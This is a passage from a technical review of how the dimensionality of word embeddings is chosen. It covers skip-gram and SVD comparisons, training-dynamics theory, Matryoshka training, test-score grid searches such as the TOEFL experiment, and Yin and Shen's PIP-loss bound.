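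Levy and Goldberg trained models on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533, and measured how far each was from the best possible value of the training objective. With one negative sample, skip-gram was 31.4% away at 100 dimensions, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000, while SVD of a shifted PPMI table improved only from 26.1% to 24.2%. With 15 negative samples, going from 100 to 1,000 dimensions brought skip-gram from 7.8% to 6.0%, while SVD stayed at about 266%. How much skip-gram gains from extra dimensions therefore depends on the number of negative samples.

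A better fit to the training objective did not reliably give better similarities. The unreduced PPMI table came within 0.0001% of the objective's best value with one negative sample, but it scored 0.605 on WordSim-353, against 0.633 for 1,000-dimensional skip-gram and 0.652 for SVD. On grammar analogies, skip-gram's best score was 62.7% and SVD's was 44.8%. Levy and Goldberg conjecture that skip-gram does better on these because it gives more weight to frequent pairs, and grammar questions depend on common words such as *the* and *had*.

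### Narrow models are not shortened wide ones

The first 100 directions of an SVD are the same whether the builder keeps 100 or 300, but a 100-dimensional skip-gram model is not simply the first 100 dimensions of a 300-dimensional one. Part of the difference is superficial, because each model's coordinates can be rotated arbitrarily, and principal component analysis can remove that rotation.

Because of the unequal weights, models with different numbers of dimensions differ in a way that rotation cannot remove. In the four-cell example, the best two-dimensional model fits the table exactly, and keeping only its strongest direction gives 0.43 in every cell. The best one-dimensional model gives 0.53, 0.38, 0.48 and 0.34, so it is not the two-dimensional model with its weaker direction removed. The same can happen between 100 and 300 dimensions.

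Models of different sizes are therefore comparable only through relations between words, and part of any difference in those comes from the random seed.

### Directions learned in order

Finding the best fit with unequal weights is a hard computational problem in general, so Levy and Goldberg's result did not settle which compromise training reaches. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a simplified version. They replaced the word2vec loss with a fourth-order approximation that is accurate for short vectors, used the same vector for a word and for that word as a context, and chose weights that make every pair count equally. The loss then becomes the squared difference between the table of inner products and a target table with the cells

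M(i, j) = [p(i, j) − p(i)p(j)] / ½[p(i, j) + p(i)p(j)]

The target is close to PMI for pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts. For *spinach* and *garlic*, the target is 0.609 and PMI is 0.629. For a pair that never occurs together, the target is −2 rather than PMI's minus infinity, so rare pairs no longer dominate a squared-error fit.

By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best d-dimensional vectors consist of the d strongest directions of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue λ (its strength in the table), up to a rotation. The exponent of 0.5 on λ follows from the objective here.

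Karkada and colleagues also worked out the order of learning. If the vectors start very close to zero, each direction grows along an S-shaped curve, at first imperceptibly and then quickly, and levels off at λ. The time this takes is about

τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/ε)

where ε is the direction's initial strength. With ε at one millionth, a direction with λ = 10 appears after about 1.6 units of training time and one with λ = 5 after about 3.1. Training picks up directions from strongest to weakest until it stops or has used all d dimensions.

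In this theory, a 100-dimensional model has the same cosines as a 300-dimensional one reduced to its 100 strongest directions. Stopping a wide model's training early has much the same effect as training a narrow one. A wider model's extra directions are weaker than those it shares with the narrow model, but they can still change a word's nearest neighbour, as the weakest column did in the eight-word table.

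The test used 200-dimensional vectors for the 10,000 most frequent words in two billion words of Wikipedia. The scores below are for Google's analogies and for WordSim-353 and MEN, two sets of word pairs with human ratings.

| vectors | analogies | MEN | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| SVD of M | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
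| SVD of PPMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The first four methods have nearly the same similarity scores, so the analogy results and the directions are better evidence for the theory. The strongest direction in both word2vec and the simplified model was closest to personal names (*jones*, *scott*, *gary*), much as Bullinaria and Levy found with PPMI. The next two concerned government and geography. By the hundredth direction, the closest words no longer had an obvious common theme.

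Karkada and colleagues regard the tiny starting values and the smooth, noise-free training as technical conveniences, but the approximate loss and the equal weights as real departures from word2vec. When they added each departure separately to ordinary word2vec, the approximate loss hardly changed how the directions grew, while the equal weights produced the clean separation into steps. In ordinary word2vec the directions mix mildly during training, although its standard settings, such as skipping many occurrences of very common words, partly even out the weights.

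The order of learning is therefore a good first approximation for common words. It is less reliable for rare words, which the experiment left out and which suffer most from unequal weights. The theory also implies that two runs on the same corpus end with identical cosines, but a word's neighbours differed somewhat between Pierrejean and Tanguy's repeated runs.

Wider models also changed the cosines more than the rankings. In analogies such as *France* is to *Paris* as *Japan* is to *Tokyo*, Karkada and colleagues found that the cosine between the calculated vector and the correct word's vector fell sharply as d grew. Accuracy often stayed high because the cosines for competing words fell too. The researchers attribute the falling cosines to noise, because a few strong directions contain most of what such word pairs share, and later directions mainly add variation that differs from pair to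 pair.

### Why fewer dimensions might reduce noise

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) explains the benefit of few dimensions with a model of how text arises. The topic is a point c that moves slowly and at random through a d-dimensional space as the text goes on. At each moment, the probability of producing a word w is proportional to e^(c·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. Words whose vectors point in similar directions are likely at the same moments, so they tend to occur near each other.

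Arora and colleagues assume that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions. They then prove that, for neighbouring words,

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w·v_w′ / d

Levy and Goldberg derived a similar equation, but only for vectors with very many dimensions. In this model, the equation holds only for vectors with few dimensions, because n vectors can spread evenly over d dimensions only if n is much larger than d. An early version of the paper, *Random Walks on Context Spaces* (2015), by Arora, Li and colleagues, sets d below the square root of n, or about 316 for a vocabulary of 100,000. This range is convenient for the proof and is not an estimate of the best number of dimensions.

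Isotropy also provides a way to reduce noise. If vectors spread evenly, the squared length of any vector is roughly proportional to its average squared inner product with all the words in the vocabulary. Applied to the difference between the vectors of words a and b, this gives

‖v_a − v_b‖² ∝ average over w of [PMI(a, w) − PMI(b, w)]²

Each PMI is estimated from a finite corpus and contains sampling error, but the distance between a and b combines thousands of PMIs. If the errors are independent and average zero, much of the noise should cancel. Arora and colleagues use this to explain why analogies work despite the errors of 5% or more they found in individual inner products. An analogy combines three inner products, and the gap between the best answer and the runner-up is not very large, so errors of that size could change the answer.

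This is a possible mechanism for Landauer and Dumais's conjecture that limiting the number of dimensions corrects errors in estimates of closeness. It replaces the common explanation that smaller models generalise better. Arora and colleagues consider that explanation fallacious because the training never refers to analogies, so there is no prior reason to expect a smaller model to do better on them. In the early version they suggest three ways in which training can go too far: fitting the PMI table more closely than the approximation justifies, using so many dimensions that the vectors are no longer isotropic, and relying on the noisy estimates for rare pairs.

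The weak point is the assumption of isotropy, that word vectors are spread about evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues report that it holds reasonably well for their own vectors, but Mu and Viswanath found a large common component and a few dominant directions in word2vec and GloVe. The directions in Karkada and colleagues' solution also have unequal strengths, so a wider model adds mostly weak ones and the loss of isotropy may do less harm. This better fits the finding in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) that skip-gram kept most of its accuracy on word tests even at 10,000 dimensions.

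### Training that sets its own length

All of these methods give every word the same number of dimensions. Nalisnick and Ravi (2015), in *Learning the Dimensionality of Word Embeddings*, object that *race* has several meanings and *regatta* only one, so a single length is likely to be too short for one or too long for the other. In their stochastic-dimension skip-gram, the length z is a random quantity that the program learns along with the vectors. A word, a context and a length have a joint probability proportional to e^(−E), where

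E(w, c, z) = z log a − Σ (w_j c_j − μw_j² − μc_j²), summed over j = 1 to z

The constant a is greater than 1, so each extra coordinate carries a fixed penalty of log a, and μ sets a penalty on large entries. For a given pair, length z + 1 is more probable than length z only if the product of the pair's entries in the next coordinate, minus the penalties on those entries, exceeds log a. Unused coordinates are zero, so including one more divides the probability by a. The probabilities of all the lengths that extend into the unused coordinates therefore have a finite sum, even though z has no upper limit.

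For each training pair, the program draws lengths from this distribution and updates the vectors. On average, the updates raise the total probability of the observed context across all lengths, so lengths whose coordinates help predict the context become more probable. The vectors start with ten coordinates, and the program adds one whenever a draw exceeds the longest length in use. The closer a is to 1, the more readily the vectors grow.

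Nalisnick and Ravi trained the model on a billion words of Wikipedia. On WordSim-353 it scored 0.620, slightly better than ordinary skip-gram with 50 dimensions (0.607) and clearly worse than skip-gram with 200 (0.696). The three models ranked in the same order on MEN. Learning the number of dimensions therefore didn't remove the advantage of a larger fixed size.

In a companion model that predicts a word from its surroundings, the learned vectors had an expected length of 19 dimensions for *photon* and 150 for *race*. Length correlated with frequency but didn't always follow it. *William*, the 482nd most common word, had an expected length of 62, closer to those of much rarer words.

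In the skip-gram version, the distribution for *race* had one peak at about 70 dimensions and another at about 100. Cutting the vectors off at the first peak gave nearest neighbours related to car racing, while cutting them off at the second gave neighbours related to the anthropological sense. The number of dimensions therefore changed which meaning the neighbours represented, but this is one word, which Nalisnick and Ravi picked because it has several meanings.

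### Vectors that work at several lengths

Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, produces a single vector whose first m coordinates also work alone. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022), by Kusupati and colleagues, introduced it for vectors that a neural network computes for whole inputs, such as images. The program calculates the usual training loss several times, each time on a different number of leading coordinates, and minimises the weighted sum:

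L = Σ ω_m L(first m coordinates), summed over the chosen lengths m

The lengths usually double, as in 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2,048, so even a long vector needs only about a dozen loss terms. *MIPIC* (2026) notes that weighting these terms equally is a common choice. Kusupati and colleagues report that lengths between the trained ones also work well.

*X-Embedding* (2026), a system for searching patents in several languages, uses vectors of only two sizes, 64 and 1,024 dimensions. Its loss is λL₆₄ + (1 − λ)L₁₀₂₄, where λ is now a weight between 0 and 1. To shorten a query or document vector, the program keeps the first 64 coordinates and rescales them to length 1, and no retraining is needed.

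The sum removes much of the freedom to rotate. With lengths 64 and 1,024, the builder can still rotate the first 64 coordinates among themselves, and the other 960 among themselves, without changing any cosine in the loss. Mixing the two groups would generally change the short vectors' cosines. If the sum includes every length from 1 to 1,024, only the signs of the coordinates remain free, so each coordinate has a fixed role. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) studies this full version and calls the version with spaced lengths "sparse".

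Matryoshka training does not automatically order the coordinates well, because the same leading coordinates have to serve both the short vectors and the full one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecMRL* that the standard loss has no explicit constraint to make the leading part a good compact code. They rearrange the space into directions derived from the model's parameters, order these by importance, and keep the leading ones. On MTEB, a large collection of tests for text embeddings, this beat standard Matryoshka training at every reduced length they tried, with larger gains at shorter lengths. Their method with half the dimensions also beat the standard method at full length. Sorting directions by importance, as SVD does, therefore still helps after training that aims for nested vectors.

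Shorter and longer versions of a vector may also represent different levels of detail. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) examined ordinary Matryoshka models trained only for search and found that the structure of their leading coordinates tracks depth in a taxonomy of concepts. The result held for three networks, with shuffled and reversed coordinates as controls. If short vectors mainly distinguish broad categories, two concepts in the same category could be close at a short length and further apart at a longer one without either cosine being wrong.

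### The width of language models' token embeddings

Large language models learn a table of vectors for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of dimensions in each vector usually equals the width of the network's other layers, so designers choose it based on the capacity and computing requirements of the whole model, with little regard for word similarity.

Kataiwa and colleagues asked whether token embedding tables need their hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In both the older word vectors and Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, they found intrinsic dimensions far below the number of dimensions in the tables. They suggest that a large share of the parameters may be redundant. Token embeddings are a natural place to reduce a model's size because they are stored parameters, whereas the network computes sentence embeddings anew each time.

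Such estimates can be too low or too high. Kataiwa and colleagues' estimate for their control was far too low, while *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) identifies a group of unusually short vectors that raises estimates. Estimates also vary between tokens. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* found that, in a medium-sized GPT-2 model, tokens with more coherent sets of neighbours tended to have lower estimates. A width that suits one token's neighbourhood may therefore be too small for another's, and an average over the vocabulary does not show which tokens would lose their neighbours in a narrower table.

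## Choosing the number of dimensions by test scores

Researchers usually choose the number of dimensions with a grid search. They build spaces of several sizes, score each one on a test such as TOEFL or WordSim-353, and keep the size that scores best. This requires no theory of how many dimensions word meaning has, but the result depends on the test, the corpus and, in part, chance.

### The TOEFL experiment

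Landauer and Dumais found their peak at around 300 dimensions in this way. Their text came from the 30,473 articles in an encyclopedia for young students. They took up to the first 2,000 characters of each article as a sample, which gave 4.6 million words, or about 151 per sample. The table covered the words that occurred in at least two samples. To fill each cell, they took the logarithm of one plus the word's count in the sample and divided it by the word's entropy. Entropy is higher for words spread evenly over many samples, so those words counted for less.

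After reducing the table by SVD, Landauer and Dumais tested the vectors on 80 retired synonym questions from TOEFL, each with four options. For six questions, the encyclopedia lacked the given word, the correct option or both, so they awarded a quarter of a point for each, the average score from guessing.

At about 300 dimensions the program scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4%. It correctly answered 50 of the 74 questions it could attempt. A large sample of people from non-English-speaking countries applying to American colleges averaged 51.6. The program's errors also somewhat resembled the applicants'. Among the wrong options, the cosines had a correlation of 0.44 with how often the applicants chose each one.

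Guessing gives 25%, so Landauer and Dumais also reported scores corrected for guessing, (score − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), which turns 64.4% into 52.5%. The last column shows the corrected scores converted back into the number of questions answered correctly. Guessing would get about 20 right.

| dimensions | corrected score | questions right, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13% | about 28 |
| around 300 | 45–53% | about 47–52 |
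| 30,473 (no reduction) | 16% | about 30 |

Computing limits kept them from trying any size between 1,050 and the full 30,473. To check that the scores really rose and then fell, they fitted one logarithmic curve to the scores below 300 dimensions and another to those above. They left out the score for the unreduced table, and also the score at 300 because they had picked it as the peak. The correlations were 0.98 for the rise and −0.86 for the fall, both with p below 0.0002.

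These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because they are calculated as if the scores were independent. All the scores come from the same 80 questions, and the 350-dimensional vectors are the 300-dimensional ones with 50 more coordinates, so much of the chance variation in neighbouring scores is shared. The curve also dipped at 200 dimensions. Landauer and Dumais could not explain the dip, though they noted that a very small change in the cosines can change which option the program picks.

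### What 80 questions can show

If the questions are a random sample of possible synonym questions, a score of 64.4% on 80 of them has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points, or about four questions. The gap of about 22 questions between 300 dimensions and the unreduced table is much too large to be luck. The scores around 300 dimensions all fall between 47 and 52 correct answers, and differences that small could be luck. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a few hundred dimensions worked better for this table than three or 30,473, but very weak evidence that 300 worked better than 250 or 400.

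In a footnote, Landauer and Dumais criticised a study of children's reading because its 100-question vocabulary test could not reliably detect the small gains one would expect. In their own analysis of how learning depends on the amount of text, they used a finer measure than the number of right answers. This measure was the cosine of the given word with the correct option, minus its average cosine with the three wrong options, divided by the standard deviation of those three cosines. It distinguishes narrowly right answers from clearly right ones, but their comparison of dimensions counted only right answers.

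Another objection is that they tuned the model on the test they used to judge it. They concede in a footnote that the search "takes some advantage of chance". But they argue that no number of dimensions should be much better than any other unless something like their proposed mechanism is at work, and that they fitted everything else in the model to the encyclopedia, not the test.

This is good evidence that the peak is not an accident, but it is weaker support for the 64.4% score. The highest of some twenty noisy scores tends to overstate how good the vectors are, so the near-perfect match with the applicants is probably slightly overstated too. Measuring by how much would have required a second set of questions.

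### Larger corpora and other tests

Bullinaria and Levy used the same 80 questions, with a few spellings changed to British ones, alongside three other tests. On their two-billion-word corpus, ordinary SVD vectors did best at several thousand dimensions, and their scores showed no sign of a large peak at a few hundred.

Reduction also helped Bullinaria and Levy only slightly, because their unreduced vectors were already good. Those built from the British National Corpus, which has about twenty times as much text as the encyclopedia samples, scored 83.75% on TOEFL. Bullinaria and Levy counted adjacent words, while Landauer and Dumais counted words in whole passages. Passage counts record a word's use imprecisely, and Bullinaria and Levy suggest that SVD makes up for this. If so, part of the steep peak at 300 comes from using passage counts rather than from word meaning in general.

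The best size also depended on the amount of text. On twelve parts of the corpus, each of about 165 million words, the best sizes fell to between 700 and 1,400 dimensions with a lower weighting exponent, and to between 1,000 and 1,600 with the leading directions removed. Presumably a larger corpus gives more reliable counts, which makes more of the weak directions worth keeping. The best size also varied by test. With the lower exponent, it was 1,400 for TOEFL but 700 for the test of grouping 60 nouns into categories.

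The full corpus gave a TOEFL score of 100% with 5,000 dimensions and an exponent of 0.25, and also with 4,000 dimensions after removing the 660 leading directions. Bullinaria and Levy warned against taking either result at face value, because trying many settings and reporting the best one breaks the normal rules for choosing a model. The second setting was far from the best on the other three tests.

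To avoid this, they chose the settings using the other three tests and only then looked at TOEFL. The chosen settings, 5,000 dimensions and an exponent of 0.25, gave a TOEFL score of 100% on the standard corpus and 97.5% on a version without function words. They thought even this could be luck, since the twelve smaller corpora gave less consistent settings.

Lebret and Collobert (2014), in *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations*, varied the number of dimensions for a different kind of table. They counted how often each word appeared within five or ten places of each of the 10,000 most frequent words in 1.6 billion words of English Wikipedia. They then converted the counts into probabilities, took square roots, and applied principal component analysis. The method is called Hellinger PCA because the distance between two rows of square roots is proportional to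 the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

In one table from Lebret and Collobert, the best number of dimensions depended on the test. On WordSim-353 and a set of 65 common word pairs, gains levelled off between 300 and 1,200 dimensions. On 2,034 pairs in which one word is rare or complex, such as *cognizance* and *knowing*, scores fell slightly after 100. On the Google analogies, scores kept rising with more dimensions, especially on questions about meaning.

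The exact positions of these turning points are somewhat uncertain. At 100 dimensions, an approximate method that Lebret and Collobert trained by gradient descent reconstructed the table with a smaller error than their principal component analysis, 440.3 against 532.2. The Eckart–Young theorem shows that no method can have a smaller squared error than an exact factorisation, so their components were probably inexact. The likely cause is rounding errors, which they mention as a danger with large tables.

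The best number of dimensions for skip-gram vectors also differs between word tests and practical tasks. Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, trained vectors on about 10 billion words of Wikipedia, web text and news, using several kinds of context, including grammatical relations and windows of one, five and ten words. Scores on TOEFL, SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 generally rose with the number of dimensions and were close to their best at about 300, whatever the kind of context.

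Melamud and colleagues also used the vectors as input to four language-processing systems: one that judges whether a sentence is favourable, one that analyses its grammar, one that finds the names of people and places, and one that works out which expressions refer to the same thing. The scores below, out of 100, are the best that any single kind of context achieved. They did not run the larger sizes on every system because of the amount of computing required.

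| dimensions | favourable or not | grammar | names | same reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77.3 | 88.9 | 93.3 | 62.3 |
| 200 | 80.2 | 88.8 | 92.8 | – |
| 600 | 82.3 | – | – | – |

Fifty dimensions were enough for analysing grammar, and using more made the results slightly worse for finding names. Melamud and colleagues suggest that the amount of labelled training data and the type of classifier explain this. A system that learns a weight for every coordinate has more weights to estimate when the vectors are longer, whereas cosine similarity has no weights to estimate. More dimensions did help in judging whether sentences were favourable or unfavourable, perhaps because that system used only the average of a sentence's word vectors, while the others had many additional features.

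Scores may also depend on what the extra dimensions contain. On grammar, two joined 100-dimensional vectors trained on different kinds of context scored 89.1, while the best single 200-dimensional vector scored 88.8. On names, the scores were 93.1 and 92.8. These differences are small and come from the data used to tune the systems, so they are only suggestive.

### How 300 became the usual number

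Word vectors usually have 300 dimensions. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* calls 300 perhaps the most common choice and suggests that this is due to the influence of the paper that introduced skip-gram, which used it. Wang (2019), in *Single Training Dimension Selection for Word Embedding with PCA*, credits the early word2vec work and *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), and notes that 200 and 500 are also common. Neither paper traces the choice to Landauer and Dumais, whose LSA scores peaked at about 300. That peak is not independent support for using 300 with skip-gram, because it was broad and LSA and skip-gram start from different counts.

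People who teach and build these systems came to treat 300 dimensions as an established result. Slides from a University of Toronto course use a graph from the GloVe paper to show that 300 dimensions may be enough to cover the meaning of all words. The lecturer adds that this seemed true until very large language models appeared, with word vectors of over 12,000 numbers. Boykis recalls in *How big are our embeddings now and why?* that the industry generally considered about 300 enough until BERT came out in 2018 with 768.

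The convention also persists because people who download ready-made vectors get the size they come in. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) represents 363 text descriptions by averaging the Google News word2vec vectors, which have 300 dimensions and were trained on part of a corpus of about 100 billion words. It uses 50 dimensions for a model trained on the descriptions. *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* (2026) gives 100 to 300 dimensions as the typical range, but says this range is for vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words. For Toki Pona, a constructed language with a tiny vocabulary, it uses 24 dimensions, a number calculated from the corpus.

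### Training once and cutting

Wang proposed a shortcut that avoids most of the training runs in a grid search over neural models:

1. Train skip-gram vectors with a generous number of dimensions, such as 1,000.
2. Rotate them by principal component analysis, so that the coordinates run from the most variance to the least.
3. Remove the last coordinate, score the remaining vectors on a test, and repeat until few coordinates are left.
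4. Pick the size with the best balance between score and length, and train a new model of that size.

To check the method, Wang ran a full grid search, training 22 models with 5 to 1,000 dimensions on each of two corpora, Text8 and WikiText-103. Wang tested the models on WordSim-353, the rare-word pairs that Lebret and Collobert used, and MTurk-771, another set of word pairs with human ratings. The scores are correlations multiplied by 100.

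| corpus | test | best of 22 models | Wang's method | difference in chosen size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text8 | WordSim-353 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 34 |
| Text8 | rare words | 31.8 | 31.8 | 1 |
| Text8 | MTurk-771 | 56.4 | 52.9 | 65 |
| WikiText-103 | WordSim-353 | 64.8 | 64.3 | 18 |
| WikiText-103 | rare words | 38.4 | 38.3 | 10 |
| WikiText-103 | MTurk-771 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 48 |

The grid had steps of 50, so it was too coarse to resolve most of these differences in size. Starting from 500 dimensions instead of 1,000 led to the same choice. On Text8, the grid search took 22,801 minutes, while training the large model took 1,724 and the analysis took 22. Wang reports this as a speed-up of 13.1 times. That figure leaves out the final training run, but the method would still be more than six times faster if that run took as long as training the large model.

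Wang's explanation for why cutting dimensions helps is less convincing than the results. Wang argues that the later coordinates have little variance but contribute equally to inner products, and so dilute the useful ones. But an inner product is a sum of products of coordinates, so a direction in which all words have small coordinates contributes little to it. Hundreds of such directions could still add enough noise to explain a modest gain.

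The method also assumes that a model cut to different sizes scores best at about the same size as models trained separately at each size, although their vectors differ. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared cut and separately trained vectors in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, using 2.46 billion words of English Wikipedia. They labelled each word with its part of speech before training, so the noun *run* and the verb *run* had separate vectors. On the SimLex-999 nouns, 300-dimensional vectors cut to 100 dimensions by ordinary principal component analysis scored 0.406 with a window of one word and 0.378 with a window of five. Vectors trained at 100 dimensions scored 0.423 and 0.391.

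The order reversed when Xue and colleagues ran a separate analysis for each part of speech and gave frequent words more weight. The shortened vectors then scored 0.431 and 0.407. So a curve from a shortened model depends on how the builder picks the directions to cut, and a different rule could move its peak. Wang's final training run protects the quality of the vectors but does not test whether the chosen size was right.

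### Different tests, different numbers

A faster search still depends on a test. Wang's experiments find the best size for one test at a time, and newer sweeps from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the best size differs between tests.

Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained new GloVe vectors on 11.9 billion words of Wikipedia and news. They tested analogies and word pairs, and also how well a system finds names in three collections of text: one from 2003, one of 2023 news from outside the United States, and one of posts from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. The name scores, out of 100, combine the share of names the system finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

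| dimensions | Google analogies | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | names, 2003 | names, 2023 news | names, posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.5% | 0.431 | 0.256 | 89.74 | 84.64 | 35.65 |
| 100 | 60.1% | 0.455 | 0.291 | 90.34 | 85.55 | 36.33 |
| 200 | 69.6% | 0.480 | 0.326 | 90.69 | 85.68 | 37.46 |
| 300 | 71.8% | 0.486 | 0.338 | 90.72 | 84.89 | 37.17 |

Analogy and word-pair scores improve up to 300 dimensions, the largest size Carlson and colleagues trained, so the table can't show where the improvement would stop. The name scores flatten or peak at 200, but the differences between them are small, and each score comes from a single trained system. The 2014 GloVe vectors did best on the 2023 news at 100 dimensions, not 200. Carlson and colleagues trained the 200- and 300-dimensional vectors for twice as many passes over the data as the smaller ones, so some of the improvement between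 100 and 200 may come from longer training.

Xue and colleagues trained word vectors of each size from 50 to 300 dimensions with three random seeds. On SimVerb-3500, a set of 3,500 verb pairs with human similarity ratings, the score still rose by 0.018 to 0.026 between 200 and 300 dimensions. When they kept only the verbs, or only the verbs and adverbs, in the corpus, the same increase in dimensions raised the score by only 0.004 to 0.008. The best size for a test can therefore depend on the training text, even when the test words stay the same.

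One likely reason for the disagreement is that different distinctions between words depend on different directions. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) studies an artificial vocabulary whose words each combine eight yes-or-no attributes, some of which affect co-occurrence much more than others. Analogy accuracy varied considerably with the number of dimensions. This fits Karkada and colleagues' result that training learns strong directions first, since an analogy based on a weak attribute depends on a direction learned later. A test made up mostly of broad distinctions would then reach its best score with fewer dimensions than a test of fine ones.

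The number of dimensions that sentence vectors from large neural networks need also depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* reports that two models lost very little accuracy at classifying texts when their vectors were cut to 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the original number. Losses were more noticeable in grouping similar texts. A third model, E5-large, got worse with every reduction.

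Even when a test gives a clear answer, that answer may not apply to most of the vocabulary. Xue and colleagues gave each word its own number of dimensions, based mainly on how often it occurs, with an average of 25 per word. Words that occurred at least 1,000 times kept nearly all 300 dimensions. The 86% of the vocabulary that occurred fewer than 100 times kept none, and the program replaced each of these words' vectors with an average for its group.

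With a window of one word, shortening the vectors changed the score on SimVerb-3500 from 0.371 to 0.367 and on the SimLex-999 nouns from 0.469 to 0.472, but lowered it on nouns from the rare-word set from 0.373 to 0.289. Someone who chose the size by either of the first two tests would conclude that the short vectors were as good as the full ones, although most words no longer had their own direction.

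## Choosing the number of dimensions from the corpus

A grid search needs a test, and the best number of dimensions varies from test to test. Many languages and specialist vocabularies have no suitable tests. Several researchers have therefore tried to calculate the number from the text itself.

In *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, Yin and Shen (2018) treat a co-occurrence table as a mixture of signal and random noise. Vectors with too few dimensions leave out signal, and vectors with too many include noise. The best number of dimensions minimizes the total error from both. This is a bias-variance trade-off, where bias is the error from a model that is too simple and variance is the error from fitting the accidents of a sample.

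### The PIP loss

To measure the damage, Yin and Shen needed a way to compare spaces of different sizes that ignores rotation, which changes coordinates but not cosines. They compare inner products. If E is the table of word vectors, with one row per word, then EEᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of words. The pairwise inner product loss, or PIP loss, between two spaces E and Ê is the size of the difference between these tables:

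PIP loss = ‖EEᵀ − ÊÊᵀ‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared cells. EEᵀ has one row and one column per word regardless of vector length, so the loss can be used to compare a 100-dimensional space with a 300-dimensional one.

This example uses the vectors for *spinach*, *chard* and *asphalt* with α = 1, where α is the weighting exponent on the singular values. In three dimensions, *spinach* and *chard* each have an inner product of 0.926 with themselves and 0.584 with each other. In two dimensions, all these inner products are 0.755. Four cells of the inner-product matrix change by 0.171 each, so the PIP loss is √(4 × 0.171²) = 0.342.

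In this example the full table served as the standard, but the counts in a real table contain sampling error, so reproducing them exactly is not the goal. Yin and Shen imagine the table M that an endless supply of text would give. The builder has only M + Z, where Z is noise. The oracle space consists of vectors computed from M using all d of its independent directions. The trained space consists of vectors computed from M + Z using k directions. The best k minimizes the PIP loss between the two spaces. Nobody can observe M, so Yin and Shen have to estimate the loss indirectly.

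### Lost signal and added noise

The calculation is simplest when α = 0. The columns of E and Ê then all have length 1 and are at right angles to the other columns of the same table. Expanding the square gives

loss² = ‖EEᵀ‖² + ‖ÊÊᵀ‖² − 2‖ÊᵀE‖² = d + k − 2‖ÊᵀE‖²

The quantity ‖ÊᵀE‖² measures how much of the trained space lies inside the oracle space. Each of the k trained columns has a squared length of 1, which divides between the oracle's directions and all the directions at right angles to them, E⊥. It follows that ‖ÊᵀE‖² = k − ‖ÊᵀE⊥‖², and so

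loss² = d − k + 2‖ÊᵀE⊥‖²

The term d − k is the lost signal, the number of true directions that the builder left out. It falls by 1 with each added dimension. The other term, 2‖ÊᵀE⊥‖², measures the noise, the part of the trained space that lies outside the true one, and it never decreases as k grows.

The formula also gives a rule for when to stop adding columns. Suppose a share s of the next column's squared length lies outside the true space. Adding that column changes the squared loss by −1 + 2s, so the column helps as long as less than half of its squared length is noise. With s = 0.1 the squared loss falls by 0.8, and with s = 0.7 it rises by 0.4. Noise disturbs weak directions more than strong ones, so s tends to rise with k, and the best k lies between 0 and d.

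### The general bound

With α above 0, the columns have different lengths and the loss no longer splits so neatly. Yin and Shen instead derive an upper bound on the expected loss. They assume that the cells of Z are independent, average zero and have the same standard deviation σ. If the singular values of M are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and the table has n rows, the bound is the sum of three errors:

- lost signal: √( Σ λᵢ^4α ), summed over the discarded directions, i = k + 1 to d
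- errors in strength: 2√(2n) ασ √( Σ λᵢ^(4α−2) ), summed over the kept directions, i = 1 to k
- errors in direction: √2 σ Σ (λᵢ^2α − λᵢ₊₁^2α) √( Σ 1/(λᵣ − λₛ)² ), where the outer sum runs over i = 1 to k and the inner one over all pairs with r ≤ i < s

In the three-word example there is no noise, and the lost signal at k = 2 is √(0.585⁴) = 0.342, which matches the loss calculated above. Noise causes the errors in strength by changing the singular values of the kept directions, and the errors in direction by rotating those directions. The gaps between singular values appear in the denominator because noise mixes two directions much more easily when their strengths are nearly equal.

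An established theorem also limits how far noise can rotate a set of directions, but it uses only the smallest gap in strength between directions and assumes the worst possible noise. Yin and Shen found it too loose to be much use on real data. Their version averages over random noise and uses every gap, but it is an approximation because they drop terms that are small when the noise is small compared with the gaps. It is least reliable for weak directions with nearly equal strengths, which are often the ones a builder has to decide whether to keep.

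The bound also suggests why some methods tolerate too many dimensions. Both noise errors grow with k at a rate of about λₖ^(2α−1). For a weak direction with λₖ = 0.01, the rate depends on the exponent as follows:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λₖ^(2α−1) | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

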